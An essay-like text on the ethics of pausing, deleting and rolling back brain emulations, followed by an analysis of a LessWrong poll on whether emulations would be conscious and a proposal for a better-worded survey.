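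Running an emulation very slowly also delays most of its life. At a hundredth of normal speed, Anna can't hold an ordinary conversation with her family. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether an emulation might have a right to live in real time so that it can take part in the rest of society. Such a right would protect Anna's relationships rather than the length of her life, since running slowly doesn't shorten her life by her own clock.

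*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes a theory on which even a brief shutdown of certain systems could end the existence of their subject, though a later copy might report no interruption. If so, no one could keep a promise to resume Anna, because someone else would wake. But most theories of identity allow an emulation to survive a pause on the same machine, so this possibility is a reason for caution but not a strong reason to treat every pause as a killing.

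### Deleting

If no copy remains, deletion takes away everything that Anna would have done and experienced. Bradley and Saad regard this as one of the wrongs in Emma's story. OpenMind, the fictional company developing Emma, creates and deletes large numbers of Emmas while trying to give her values that are safe for humanity. Bradley and Saad argue against justifying the deletions as self-defence, because many of the deleted Emmas were too confused to threaten anyone, the more capable ones posed no immediate threat, and OpenMind had created the danger itself. They compare deleting the more capable Emmas to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities might one day lead to a catastrophe.

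Another defence is that the emulation's life had become so bad that deletion was the lesser misfortune. Bradley and Saad consider this OpenMind's most promising answer, though it is an odd defence for the company that caused the suffering. It is also weaker for emulations than for animals in pain, because operators can pause an emulation to stop its suffering while they look for a remedy. Sandberg raises a similar problem about early emulations that wake with brain damage. He thinks it may be wrong to switch them off permanently, and is unsure whether researchers could store them and try to make a better version.

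Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, in case people want to revive them and improve their lives. Ideally, developers would store the complete state of every instance when they end its run. If that costs too much, they could keep the original model and all its inputs, which would be enough to recompute the final state. They suggest that it may be reasonable to spend around 0.1 percent of a system's budget on such storage. If a stored state had no moral importance, there would be little reason to do this for the system's own sake.

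Replacing Anna with a better emulation would not make up for deleting her. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect companies to face economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds often, because they can immediately run more productive minds on the same hardware. Many psychologically mature digital minds might then live only briefly, although they could have lived for a very long time. They suggest that this could give such minds an especially strong claim to resources for a longer life. They add that rapid replacement is worse still if death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it prevents. For example, running a hundred emulations for one year each gives the same total years of life as running one for a hundred years, but it involves a hundred deaths instead of one.

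Deleting a spare copy harms nobody in this way. If two disks hold the same state of Anna and neither copy has run since she was stopped, erasing one leaves her as well off as before, except that she has one less backup in case of accidents. But once both copies have run, each has had experiences that the other lacks, and each may want to go on.

Whether consent justifies deleting an emulation is as controversial as whether it justifies assisted dying. Storing an emulation that asks to die is a possible compromise, because it ends the experience and lets others reconsider. But the emulation might want deletion because it fears that someone will revive it and make it work or suffer, and keeping the file would leave it exposed to that risk. Consent may therefore matter for resuming an emulation as well as for stopping it.

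The accounts also differ on an emulated mouse. Tooley would say it has no right to life, whether running or stopped, because it has no concept of itself as a continuing subject. McMahan would say it has a weak interest in its future, because a mouse is only loosely connected to its later self. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) leaves open whether destroying an AI system that matters morally would be comparable to killing an animal. The comparison is particularly close for an emulated mouse, and Sandberg proposes that we assume it can suffer as a real mouse does.

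### Restoring an earlier state

Sandberg observes that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always irreversibly ends experience and identity. If an emulation is destroyed and its operators restart it from a backup, it loses only the memories it has formed since that backup. He calls this a "partial death" and says it seems less bad than an ordinary one.

How bad it is to restore an emulation to an earlier state plausibly depends on how much is lost. If operators restore Anna's state from an hour ago, the result resembles a sedative that makes a patient forget the last hour. If they restore a state from twenty years ago, they erase a marriage, a career and most of what she now cares about. The restored Anna has a future, but that may be little comfort to Anna as she was before the restoration. McMahan's account can explain why the loss grows with the age of the restored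 state, because an Anna restored from an older state shares fewer of the later Anna's memories and intentions.

This gradual view assumes that the same person comes back. If restoring a backup starts a second continuation of the earlier Anna, then the later Anna never wakes, and even an hour's rollback might end somebody's life. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival, mentions that some supporters of emulation believe a branch becomes a distinct person immediately and that ending it is death. This seems extreme for a branch that has lasted one second, but telling the Anna of Friday evening that Monday's Anna will be fine is not enough to reassure her.

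Emma's story shows that restoring an emulation to an earlier state can be worse for it than allowing gaps in its consciousness. OpenMind doesn't like to pay for an emulation that is asleep, so it often rolls Emma back to an earlier, more productive state instead of letting her sleep. For office work, it prefers a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant vacation. Emma is conscious for more of her running time than a person is, but she keeps losing her memories of what she has just lived through. An emulation that slept every night and kept its memories would be much better off.

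Consent is complicated here because Anna agrees before she has what she would lose. On Monday morning she might agree to a painful experiment on condition that the operators delete the week and restart her from Monday's state. By Friday she may have fallen in love or changed her mind about the experiment. If she then refuses the deletion, her refusal should count for more than Monday's agreement, because she is now the one who would lose the week. The promise to restart her from Monday's state does not help her, since restarting would not preserve anything she has gained since.

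Live Science describes it as an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if a backup will replace it. Current rules on self-experimentation would forbid this, though Sandberg notes that views about acceptable suffering and risk have changed before. Consent may also count for less if the operators produced it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could engineer a digital mind to agree, or copy an unusually compliant one in enormous numbers. Bradley and Saad also object to relying on Emma's consent to her treatment if it results from earlier deception and brainwashing.

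### How much life fits into a day?

A being's moral status is different from its welfare, or how well its life goes for it. Two people can have equal status although one is happy for sixteen hours a day and the other spends most of the day asleep because of an illness. For an emulation, speed and pauses can make such differences much larger. The amount of conscious time it has by its own clock is

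subjective time = speed × fraction of time spent running and conscious × elapsed time.

An emulation that runs at ten times the speed of a human brain and is awake for one hour a day, measured by an outside clock, has ten subjective hours a day. A human who sleeps for eight hours has about sixteen, not counting dreams. Over forty years, that comes to 146,000 hours for the emulation and about 234,000 for the human. The emulation would match the human if its operators ran it for 96 minutes a day, although it would still be switched off for more than nine tenths of the time.

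Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a longer life brings. They expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation that ran for one hour a day would experience about as many waking hours each day as a person does in two months. A faster emulation costs more to run, but they expect the cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed at first. An hour at ten times human speed would then cost about as much as ten hours at human speed and provide the same amount of experience.

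Subjective time matters less on some theories of welfare. Suppose Anna wrote a novel before her pause and it wins a prize while she is stopped. If welfare consists in pleasure, the prize does her no good until she wakes and hears about it, but if welfare consists in getting what one wants, the prize may improve her life even while no subjective time passes for her. Most of the 67 experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that computer systems could have welfare without subjective experience. But that question was about systems that never have any, whereas Anna has had experiences and may have more.

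The views also disagree about whether subjective time affects the strength of a being's claims. A utilitarian who wants to maximise pleasure would count the hours and how good they are, so a longer subjective future would normally give a stronger reason to save a life. Marquis's account supports the same conclusion if a larger valuable future is a greater loss. McMahan would let the amount of subjective time matter for beings that are not persons, but not for the basic wrong of killing a person. A defender of equal rights would give the emulation with ten hours a day as strong a right not to be killed as the human with sixteen. On Boonin's account, Anna's desire to live matters, and such a desire can be as strong with one hour left as with a thousand.

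People who accept equal status can still consider subjective time when they distribute scarce resources. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a treatment that could save either a younger or an older person. We may choose the younger person because they have more to gain, without thinking that the older one matters less. There is a similar reason to give spare computing time to an emulation that would gain a year of good experience from it rather than one that would gain only a day. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Bostrom and Shulman discuss, allows moral status to come in degrees, so that the same amount of suffering would count for more in a being of higher status. On his view, status depends on psychological capacities and potential, so running a mind faster would give it more experience without necessarily raising its status.

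The formula measures one individual's subjective time, not the total across copies. Ten emulations of Anna, each awake for one hour a day at ten times human speed, have a hundred subjective hours a day between them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for sometimes conflating the claim of a single being that benefits more than any human could with the combined claims of a large group. The hundred hours may give operators a strong reason to keep all ten machines running, but they don't give any one emulation, which has only ten of those hours, a stronger claim than a human who is awake for sixteen.

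## Does assuming that most humans are conscious make the poll answerable?

An emulation can have gaps in its consciousness and still be a conscious being, but that leaves open how likely it is to be one. somervta tried to collect people's estimates with a poll on LessWrong. The wording allowed respondents to mean very different things by "conscious", and mfb's condition that most humans must count as conscious rules out only some of those meanings.

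### The questions and the first results

somervta asked three questions in the comments on *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* The first was whether it is meaningful to ask if whole brain emulations would be conscious. The second, for people who answered yes, was how probable it is that they would be. The third, added after Armok_GoB's complaint, was how probable it is that a randomly selected, normally functioning human is conscious, leaving out anyone who is asleep or has neurological damage.

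By the time somervta added the third question, 19 people had answered the first, 13 of them yes. Fifteen had answered the second by giving a probability for emulations, with a mean of 0.743 and a median of 0.9. At least two of the fifteen had therefore not answered yes to the first question, although somervta had addressed the second only to people who had. With so few answers, excluding those people could change the mean noticeably. If there were exactly two of them and both gave 0, the mean of the other thirteen would be about 0.86. If both gave 1, it would be about 0.70.

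The mean is also a poor guide to what a typical respondent thought. With fifteen answers, the median of 0.9 is the eighth highest, so at least eight people gave 0.9 or more. Since the overall mean was 0.743, the other seven averaged at most about 0.56. Most respondents were therefore nearly certain, while the rest were, on average, close to undecided or more doubtful.

The written comments vary in a similar way. A user called wedrifid gave about 99 percent, and said that nearly all the remaining doubt came from the possibility that "my entire epistemology could be broken". Another commenter could not go much above 85 percent on an empirical matter without special knowledge of it. All of them had chosen to read a post about consciousness on a website where, one critic in the thread complained, many users were committed to functionalism, so their average is weak evidence of what anyone else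 believes.

The six "no" answers are hard to interpret. somervta suggested that answer for eliminativists, who deny that consciousness exists, and for anyone who thought that Hallquist's post made an invalid assumption. But an eliminativist may find the question meaningful and put the probability at 0. Someone who thinks that "conscious" has too many meanings might also answer no, as might the commenter who called the question ill-formulated because nobody knows how detailed an emulation has to be. The user lavalamp would have preferred to give a probability here too, which would have let people say that they were unsure.

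### Which definitions the majority condition excludes

The majority condition excludes definitions of consciousness that hardly any human meets, such as complete knowledge of one's own mind. If most humans have gaps in their consciousness, it also excludes definitions that require being conscious 24 hours a day. The no-24/7 condition is then redundant, as long as we apply the same standard to humans and emulations.

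The best evidence that human consciousness has gaps comes from deep cooling during surgery, but few people undergo it, so a definition that left them out could still include most humans. The majority condition therefore excludes the 24-hour definition only if ordinary sleep also contains gaps, which is probable but less certain. If most people have some experience all night, the 24-hour definition satisfies the majority condition, and only the no-24/7 condition excludes it.

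The no-24/7 condition is also useful if people hold emulations to a stricter standard than humans, which somervta's wording could lead them to do. The third question excludes humans who are asleep, but the second does not exclude emulations that are asleep or switched off. A respondent might be certain that a waking emulation would be conscious, take both questions to be about a randomly chosen moment, and assume that an emulation would spend a third of its time in dreamless sleep. This respondent would give humans a figure close to 1 and emulations 0.67. The lower figure would look like doubt about whether emulations can be conscious, though it would come entirely from the time they were assumed to spend asleep.

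Many other definitions satisfy the majority condition but differ on whether emulations are conscious. For example, a commenter called asparisi suggested that consciousness is something like the capacity to be aware of one's own existence. By this asparisi meant being able to tell oneself apart from other things and to think about how much one could change and still be oneself. Most humans can do this, though newborn babies presumably can't.

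| Definition of "conscious" | Do most humans meet it? | Does an accurate emulation meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Has experience | Yes | Disputed |
| Has experience produced by living tissue | Yes | No |
| Can tell itself apart from other things and consider how it might change | Yes | Yes |
| Has complete knowledge of its own mind | No | No |

Assuming that most humans are conscious rules out only the last row. Someone can still answer 0 under the second definition, or 1 under the third, without any opinion about whether emulations have experiences.

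How much this matters depends on how likely respondents think each definition is. Suppose a respondent gives a probability of 0.4 that somervta meant "has experience", 0.4 that he meant "has experience produced by living tissue" and 0.2 that he meant "has complete knowledge of its own mind". She thinks an emulation has a 0.8 chance of being conscious under the first definition and no chance under the other two, so her overall answer is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The majority condition rules out the last definition, which leaves the first two at 0.5 each and raises her answer to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But she would have answered 0.8 if somervta had said that "conscious" meant having experience.

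### Defining consciousness by example

The obvious remedy is to define consciousness for respondents, but people in the thread disagreed about whether anyone could. asparisi thought that explaining consciousness in terms of experience didn't help without a way to tell which things have experiences, since for all we know, rocks might have them. A commenter called Juno_Watt replied that we can define experience with examples, such as how tomatoes look.

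asparisi was asking a definition to do too much. People could point to gold and agree on what they were talking about long before chemists had a reliable test for it. In the same way, we can use examples to say what we mean by "experience" without knowing which things have it. If a definition did settle whether emulations are conscious, there would be little reason to ask anybody for a probability.

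Muehlhauser uses a careful version of this method from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel's positive examples include sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams. His negative examples include the release of growth hormone, intentions a person has but isn't thinking about, and the brain's reactions to pictures shown too briefly to notice. He defines consciousness as the most obvious feature, by the standards of everyday psychology, that all the positive examples have and all the negative ones lack.

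Muehlhauser's one change is to ask only that the feature be one that the least disputed negative examples plausibly lack, because people dispute some of the others. One negative example comes from his teenage basketball games, when he sometimes twisted his ankle and felt the pain only five seconds later, when the play had ended. He treats whatever his nervous system did with the injury during those five seconds as probably unconscious, but he allows that some part of his brain may have felt the pain before he noticed it.

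This kind of definition almost guarantees that the majority condition holds, because the positive examples come from ordinary human life and anyone who accepts them accepts that most humans are conscious. It also avoids the second row of the table. Growth hormone comes from living tissue, as pain does, so being alive cannot be what separates the two lists. Someone who thinks that only living things can have experiences may still be right, but that is a claim about what causes experience, which they have to argue for. Muehlhauser likewise lists functionalism as his own assumption, separate from the definition.

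Caviola and Saad (2025) used a similar definition in their questionnaire in *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*. They gave pleasure, pain, sights and sounds as typical cases of subjective experience, and added that people take themselves to have experiences throughout waking life and in dreams, "but not in dreamless sleep or under general anesthesia". They also told respondents not to use a notion of experience so loaded that it becomes controversial whether anything has it. This instruction serves much the same purpose as mfb's majority condition. They asked about computer systems with a "capacity" for subjective experience, so a pause or a night's sleep would not by itself change the answer.

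Before starting, respondents also had to pass a check by picking out the systems that the survey was about from a list of four. The right answers included a human brain emulation that could experience whatever a biological human can, but not an AI that did nearly all economically useful work and had no stated capacity for experience. somervta's poll had no such check, so we can't tell whether a low answer came from doubt about emulations or from a different reading of the question.

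For our purposes, the definition has the small fault of treating general anaesthesia as a clear case without experience, though some patients under anaesthesia squeeze a hand when asked, and others report dreams. A respondent who knew this might wonder whether the definition was meant to exclude those patients' experiences. Examples that don't raise this doubt, such as the release of growth hormone, would be safer.

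### Most humans at one moment, or over a lifetime?

Even with a good definition, "most humans are conscious" could be about the present moment or about people's lives as a whole. If people sleep eight hours a day, a third of the world is asleep on average. In the data that Wong and colleagues pooled, sleepers reported no experience most often after waking from N3 sleep, in 41 percent of cases. If every sleeper were in N3 and all those reports were accurate, about 14 percent of humanity would be without experience at an average moment, so most humans would still be conscious.

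The majority condition might not hold everywhere at all times, however. Siclari's volunteers could describe an experience after fewer than half of their awakenings from N2 and N3 sleep. If we count only experiences that people can describe, most of a city's inhabitants may well be unconscious at two in the morning. A definition of "conscious" could then meet the majority condition at noon and fail it that night. It would be strange to choose a definition this way, and we still think of a sleeping city as full of conscious beings.

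The condition is easier to satisfy over a lifetime. Someone who lives to eighty and sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 53 years, so they would be conscious for two thirds of their life even if sleep contained no experience. Nearly everyone is conscious at some point in their life.

But on the lifetime reading, a respondent could accept both of mfb's conditions and still count long pauses against an emulation. Suppose someone defines a conscious being as one that is conscious for at least half of its existence. Most humans meet this definition, so it satisfies the majority condition. It doesn't require consciousness around the clock, so it also satisfies the no-24/7 condition. Yet it excludes an emulation that is awake for one hour a day and switched off for the rest, if we measure time by an outside clock and count the emulation as existing while it is off. A question about the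 capacity for experience avoids this problem because it sets no minimum number of hours.

### What the condition does to the probabilities

Once we have settled on a definition, "most humans are conscious" becomes a claim about the world, and we can ask how likely emulations are to be conscious if it is true. Let *E* stand for "emulations are conscious" and *H* for "most humans are conscious". The probability of *E* given *H* is

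P(*E* | *H*) = P(*E* and *H*) / P(*H*).

It is natural to think that *E* implies *H*. An emulation copies a human brain, and it would be very odd if the copies had experiences while most of the originals did not. If so, "*E* and *H*" is true exactly when *E* is, and the formula becomes

P(*E* | *H*) = P(*E*) / P(*H*).

A commenter called CAE_Jones was about 98 percent sure that other humans are conscious. Dividing the poll's mean of 0.743 by 0.98 gives about 0.76. Assuming that most humans are conscious hardly changes the answer, because people who are already nearly certain of it learn very little from the assumption.

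The condition makes a big difference only for people who seriously doubt that most humans are conscious. Suppose someone puts P(*H*) at 0.6 and P(*E*) at 0.55. Then P(*E* | *H*) is 0.55 / 0.6, or about 0.92. If we assume human consciousness, this person is more confident about emulations than CAE_Jones's figure and the poll's mean would suggest for an average respondent. Anyone who saw only the 0.55 would mistake them for a sceptic about emulations, when nearly all their doubt is about consciousness in general. For a strict eliminativist, P(*H*) is 0, so the formula is undefined.

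Not everyone in the thread accepted that *E* implies *H*. One commenter claimed to be more sure that emulations would be conscious than that the original humans were. The commenter reasoned that people who had been through uploading might lose their misconceptions about it and so become self-aware enough to pass some threshold. This may have been partly a joke, but the position is consistent if consciousness is defined as requiring a high degree of self-awareness.

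Without the implication, P(*E*) and P(*H*) don't determine P(*E* | *H*). Suppose P(*E*) is 0.743 and P(*H*) is 0.9. The probability that both are true is at most 0.743. It is at least 0.743 − 0.1 = 0.643, because the probability that *E* is true and *H* is false can't exceed 0.1. Dividing by 0.9 gives a range for P(*E* | *H*) from about 0.71 to about 0.83. If *E* and *H* were independent, it would be 0.743.

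This helps to explain why Armok_GoB was still dissatisfied after somervta added the question about humans. Armok_GoB wrote that the questions were now good but that the displayed results didn't use the correlation between the answers, which had been the point of asking. The software showed each question's results separately.

A poll with two respondents shows what such results leave out. Suppose the answers for emulations are 0.4 and 0.6, and those for humans are 0.6 and 1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.8, whichever person gave which answer. If *E* implies *H*, we can calculate each person's P(*E* | *H*):

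| | Emulations | Humans | Emulations, if most humans are conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pairing, Ann | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| First pairing, Ben | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second pairing, Ann | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second pairing, Ben | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

If Ann and Ben assume that humans are conscious, they nearly agree about emulations in the first pairing. In the second, Ben is certain that emulations are conscious, while Ann thinks they probably aren't. The averages don't distinguish the two cases.

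Keeping each person's answers together would solve this problem. Caviola and Saad did this in their survey, so it was possible to check whether people were consistent. They asked how likely it is that anyone will ever create a digital mind (a computer system capable of subjective experience), and later how likely it is that nobody ever will. About 70 percent of respondents gave answers that added up to within five percentage points of 100. But paired answers would not be enough for people who reject the implication from *E* to *H*, because even one person's P(*E*) and P(*H*) allow a range of values for P(*E* | *H*). We would have to ask those people for P(*E* | *H*) directly.

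The third question is also about one randomly selected human, while *H* is about most humans, so the answer can differ from P(*H*). Someone who answers 0.9 may think there is a 90 percent chance that everyone is conscious and a 10 percent chance that nobody is, which makes their P(*H*) 0.9. If they are certain that exactly nine people in ten are conscious, their P(*H*) is 1. It could be as low as 0.8, if they think there is an 80 percent chance that everyone is conscious and a 20 percent chance that exactly half of humanity is. Few people believe that only some healthy adults are conscious, so the difference seldom matters, but a poll could avoid it by asking about most humans.

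### What most humans would say about emulations

The claim that most humans are conscious is easy to confuse with the claim that most humans would regard emulations as conscious. The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan argued about the second claim in 2016 and 2017, and disagreed about how humans would treat emulations. Hanson calls emulations "ems" and writes about a possible future economy run by them.

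In an Econlib (2016) post, Caplan writes that he does not think ems would really be conscious. In another Econlib (2016) post, he predicts that people would treat ems worse than non-human mammals, more like characters in video games. He thinks people's feelings depend heavily on whether something is an animal or a machine, and he cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change abruptly once a human-looking character turns out to be a machine.

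Hanson answered in the Overcoming Bias post *Human Seems Low Dimensional* with a survey that Gray and colleagues published in *Science* in 2007. About 2,400 people compared thirteen characters in pairs, among them a baby, a dog, a dead woman, a robot and God, and judged which of the two had more of various mental capacities. One factor, which the researchers called "experience", accounted for 88 percent of the variation in these judgments. It covered pain, pleasure, fear, consciousness and several other capacities, and people strongly preferred not to harm characters who scored high on it. A second factor, "agency", accounted for another 8 percent and covered self-control, planning and similar abilities.

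Hanson argued that this made it unlikely that what a character is made of was a separate factor. He expected people to rate an em high on experience because it would be more articulate than most humans and would act as if it felt pain and joy. He offered to bet $10,000 that people in a larger survey would give high experience ratings to fictional robots that behave like people, such as those in *Westworld*.

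Caplan declined the bet in an Econlib (2017) post, partly because he doubted that survey answers predict how people behave. He says most people who speak up for vegetarianism still eat meat. He offered instead to bet that no country of more than ten million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend its constitutional ban on slavery to AIs. One reader thought the opposite, that people who call ems mere programs might start treating them as human after a little time with one.

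After studying the original survey, Caplan wrote in a second Econlib post (2017) that the robot had scored almost 0 on experience, lower than the dead woman. He was willing to bet up to $500 that an em would score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 on which a fetus and a man in a vegetative state had each scored about 0.5.

The survey doesn't settle their dispute. A robot that nobody has heard speak is a poor stand-in for an emulation that talks about its childhood. But with only one robot among thirteen characters, a separate factor for what a body is made of could hardly have explained much of the variation, even if people cared a lot about it. Hanson seems to have seen the need for more data, because he later offered another bet about a survey with at least twice as many characters.

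Such a survey would not tell us whether emulations are conscious. Hanson himself says he is trying to predict what typical people will think, not what is philosophically correct. People would judge an emulation largely by its behaviour. Functionalists and biological theorists both expect an accurate emulation to behave like a person, so the public's reaction to that behaviour gives no reason to prefer either view. Caplan's bets on legal rights have the same limitation, since slave owners denied plainly conscious people the right to quit their work.

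Surveys of specialists are more likely to count as evidence, because specialists may base their answers on arguments. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts how likely it is that some brain simulations could in principle have subjective experiences. The median answer was 88 percent and the mean was 81.3 percent. For machine-learning systems such as language models, the median was 70 percent. These figures are close to those of the LessWrong poll, but the experts were assessing a weaker claim. Someone who thinks that only a few very detailed simulations would have experiences can accept that claim and still doubt that emulations in general would have them.

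Caviola and Saad recruited largely through research groups and organisations concerned with digital minds and AI, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that they cite, about 36 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, which made it the most popular view but not a majority one. This is compatible with Caviola and Saad's result, because people can reject functionalism and still expect emulations to be conscious, but the comparison suggests that the 67 experts were unusually favourable to the idea of conscious emulations. Caviola and Saad also cite a larger survey of AI researchers and the American public, in which the median answer in both groups was a 50 percent chance of AI systems having subjective experience by 2050. That survey covered AI systems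 in general, so we can't infer from it what either group thinks about emulations.

Even specialists can be wrong about what their colleagues think. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to predict their own field's median answer on whether digital minds will exist by 2040. Specialists in AI research and policy predicted 32 percent on average, but their group's actual median was 50 percent. A poll that mixed up people's own views with their guesses about other people's could therefore be badly misleading.

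### A better-worded poll

A better poll would begin by telling respondents what to assume:

> Experiences include seeing a colour, feeling pain and having a vivid dream. The release of growth hormone in your body is not an experience. Something is conscious if it can have experiences, even if it has none at the moment and often goes long periods without any. Suppose scientists scan the brain of a healthy adult and run a software model of it. The model reproduces the activity of every nerve cell and connection so closely that the emulation talks and behaves as the person would. It sleeps at night, and its operators sometimes switch it off and later resume it.

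It would then ask for four percentages:

1. How likely is it that there is a correct answer to whether this emulation is conscious while it is running?
2. How likely is it that most healthy adult humans are conscious?
3. Assume that there is a correct answer and that most healthy adult humans are conscious. How likely is it that this emulation is conscious while it is running?
4. How would you answer the third question if the emulation never slept and nobody ever switched it off?

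The first question lets people express partial doubt, as lavalamp wanted. The description of the emulation addresses the complaint about missing detail, though some people may still think nerve cells and connections are the wrong level of detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, said in the thread that he would be as sure as he ever is if tests showed that the emulated connections behaved like real ones and the emulated person noticed no difference. People who think finer chemical or electrical detail matters would presumably give a lower figure, and the pollsters could ask them to say so in a comment.

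The order and choice of examples may also affect the answers. One of Caviola and Saad's experts had apparently been thinking only of machine learning when answering a question about digital minds in general, and began to revise that answer after reaching the question about brain simulations. Describing the emulation before the first question should prevent this.

Respondents give P(*E* | *H*) directly in the third question, so nobody has to work it out from two averages or decide whether *E* implies *H*. Pollsters should still publish each person's four answers together, without names, so readers can see whether people who doubt that emulations are conscious also doubt that humans are. To find out what the public would think of the emulation, pollsters can ask respondents to forecast that separately.

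The fourth question tests whether people think gaps in experience make an emulation less likely to be conscious. The definition already allows for long periods without experience, so the third and fourth answers should normally be equal. Someone who answers 60 percent to the third question and 80 percent to the fourth either has overlooked the definition or believes that the ability to sleep or be switched off is itself evidence that an emulation has no experiences at all.
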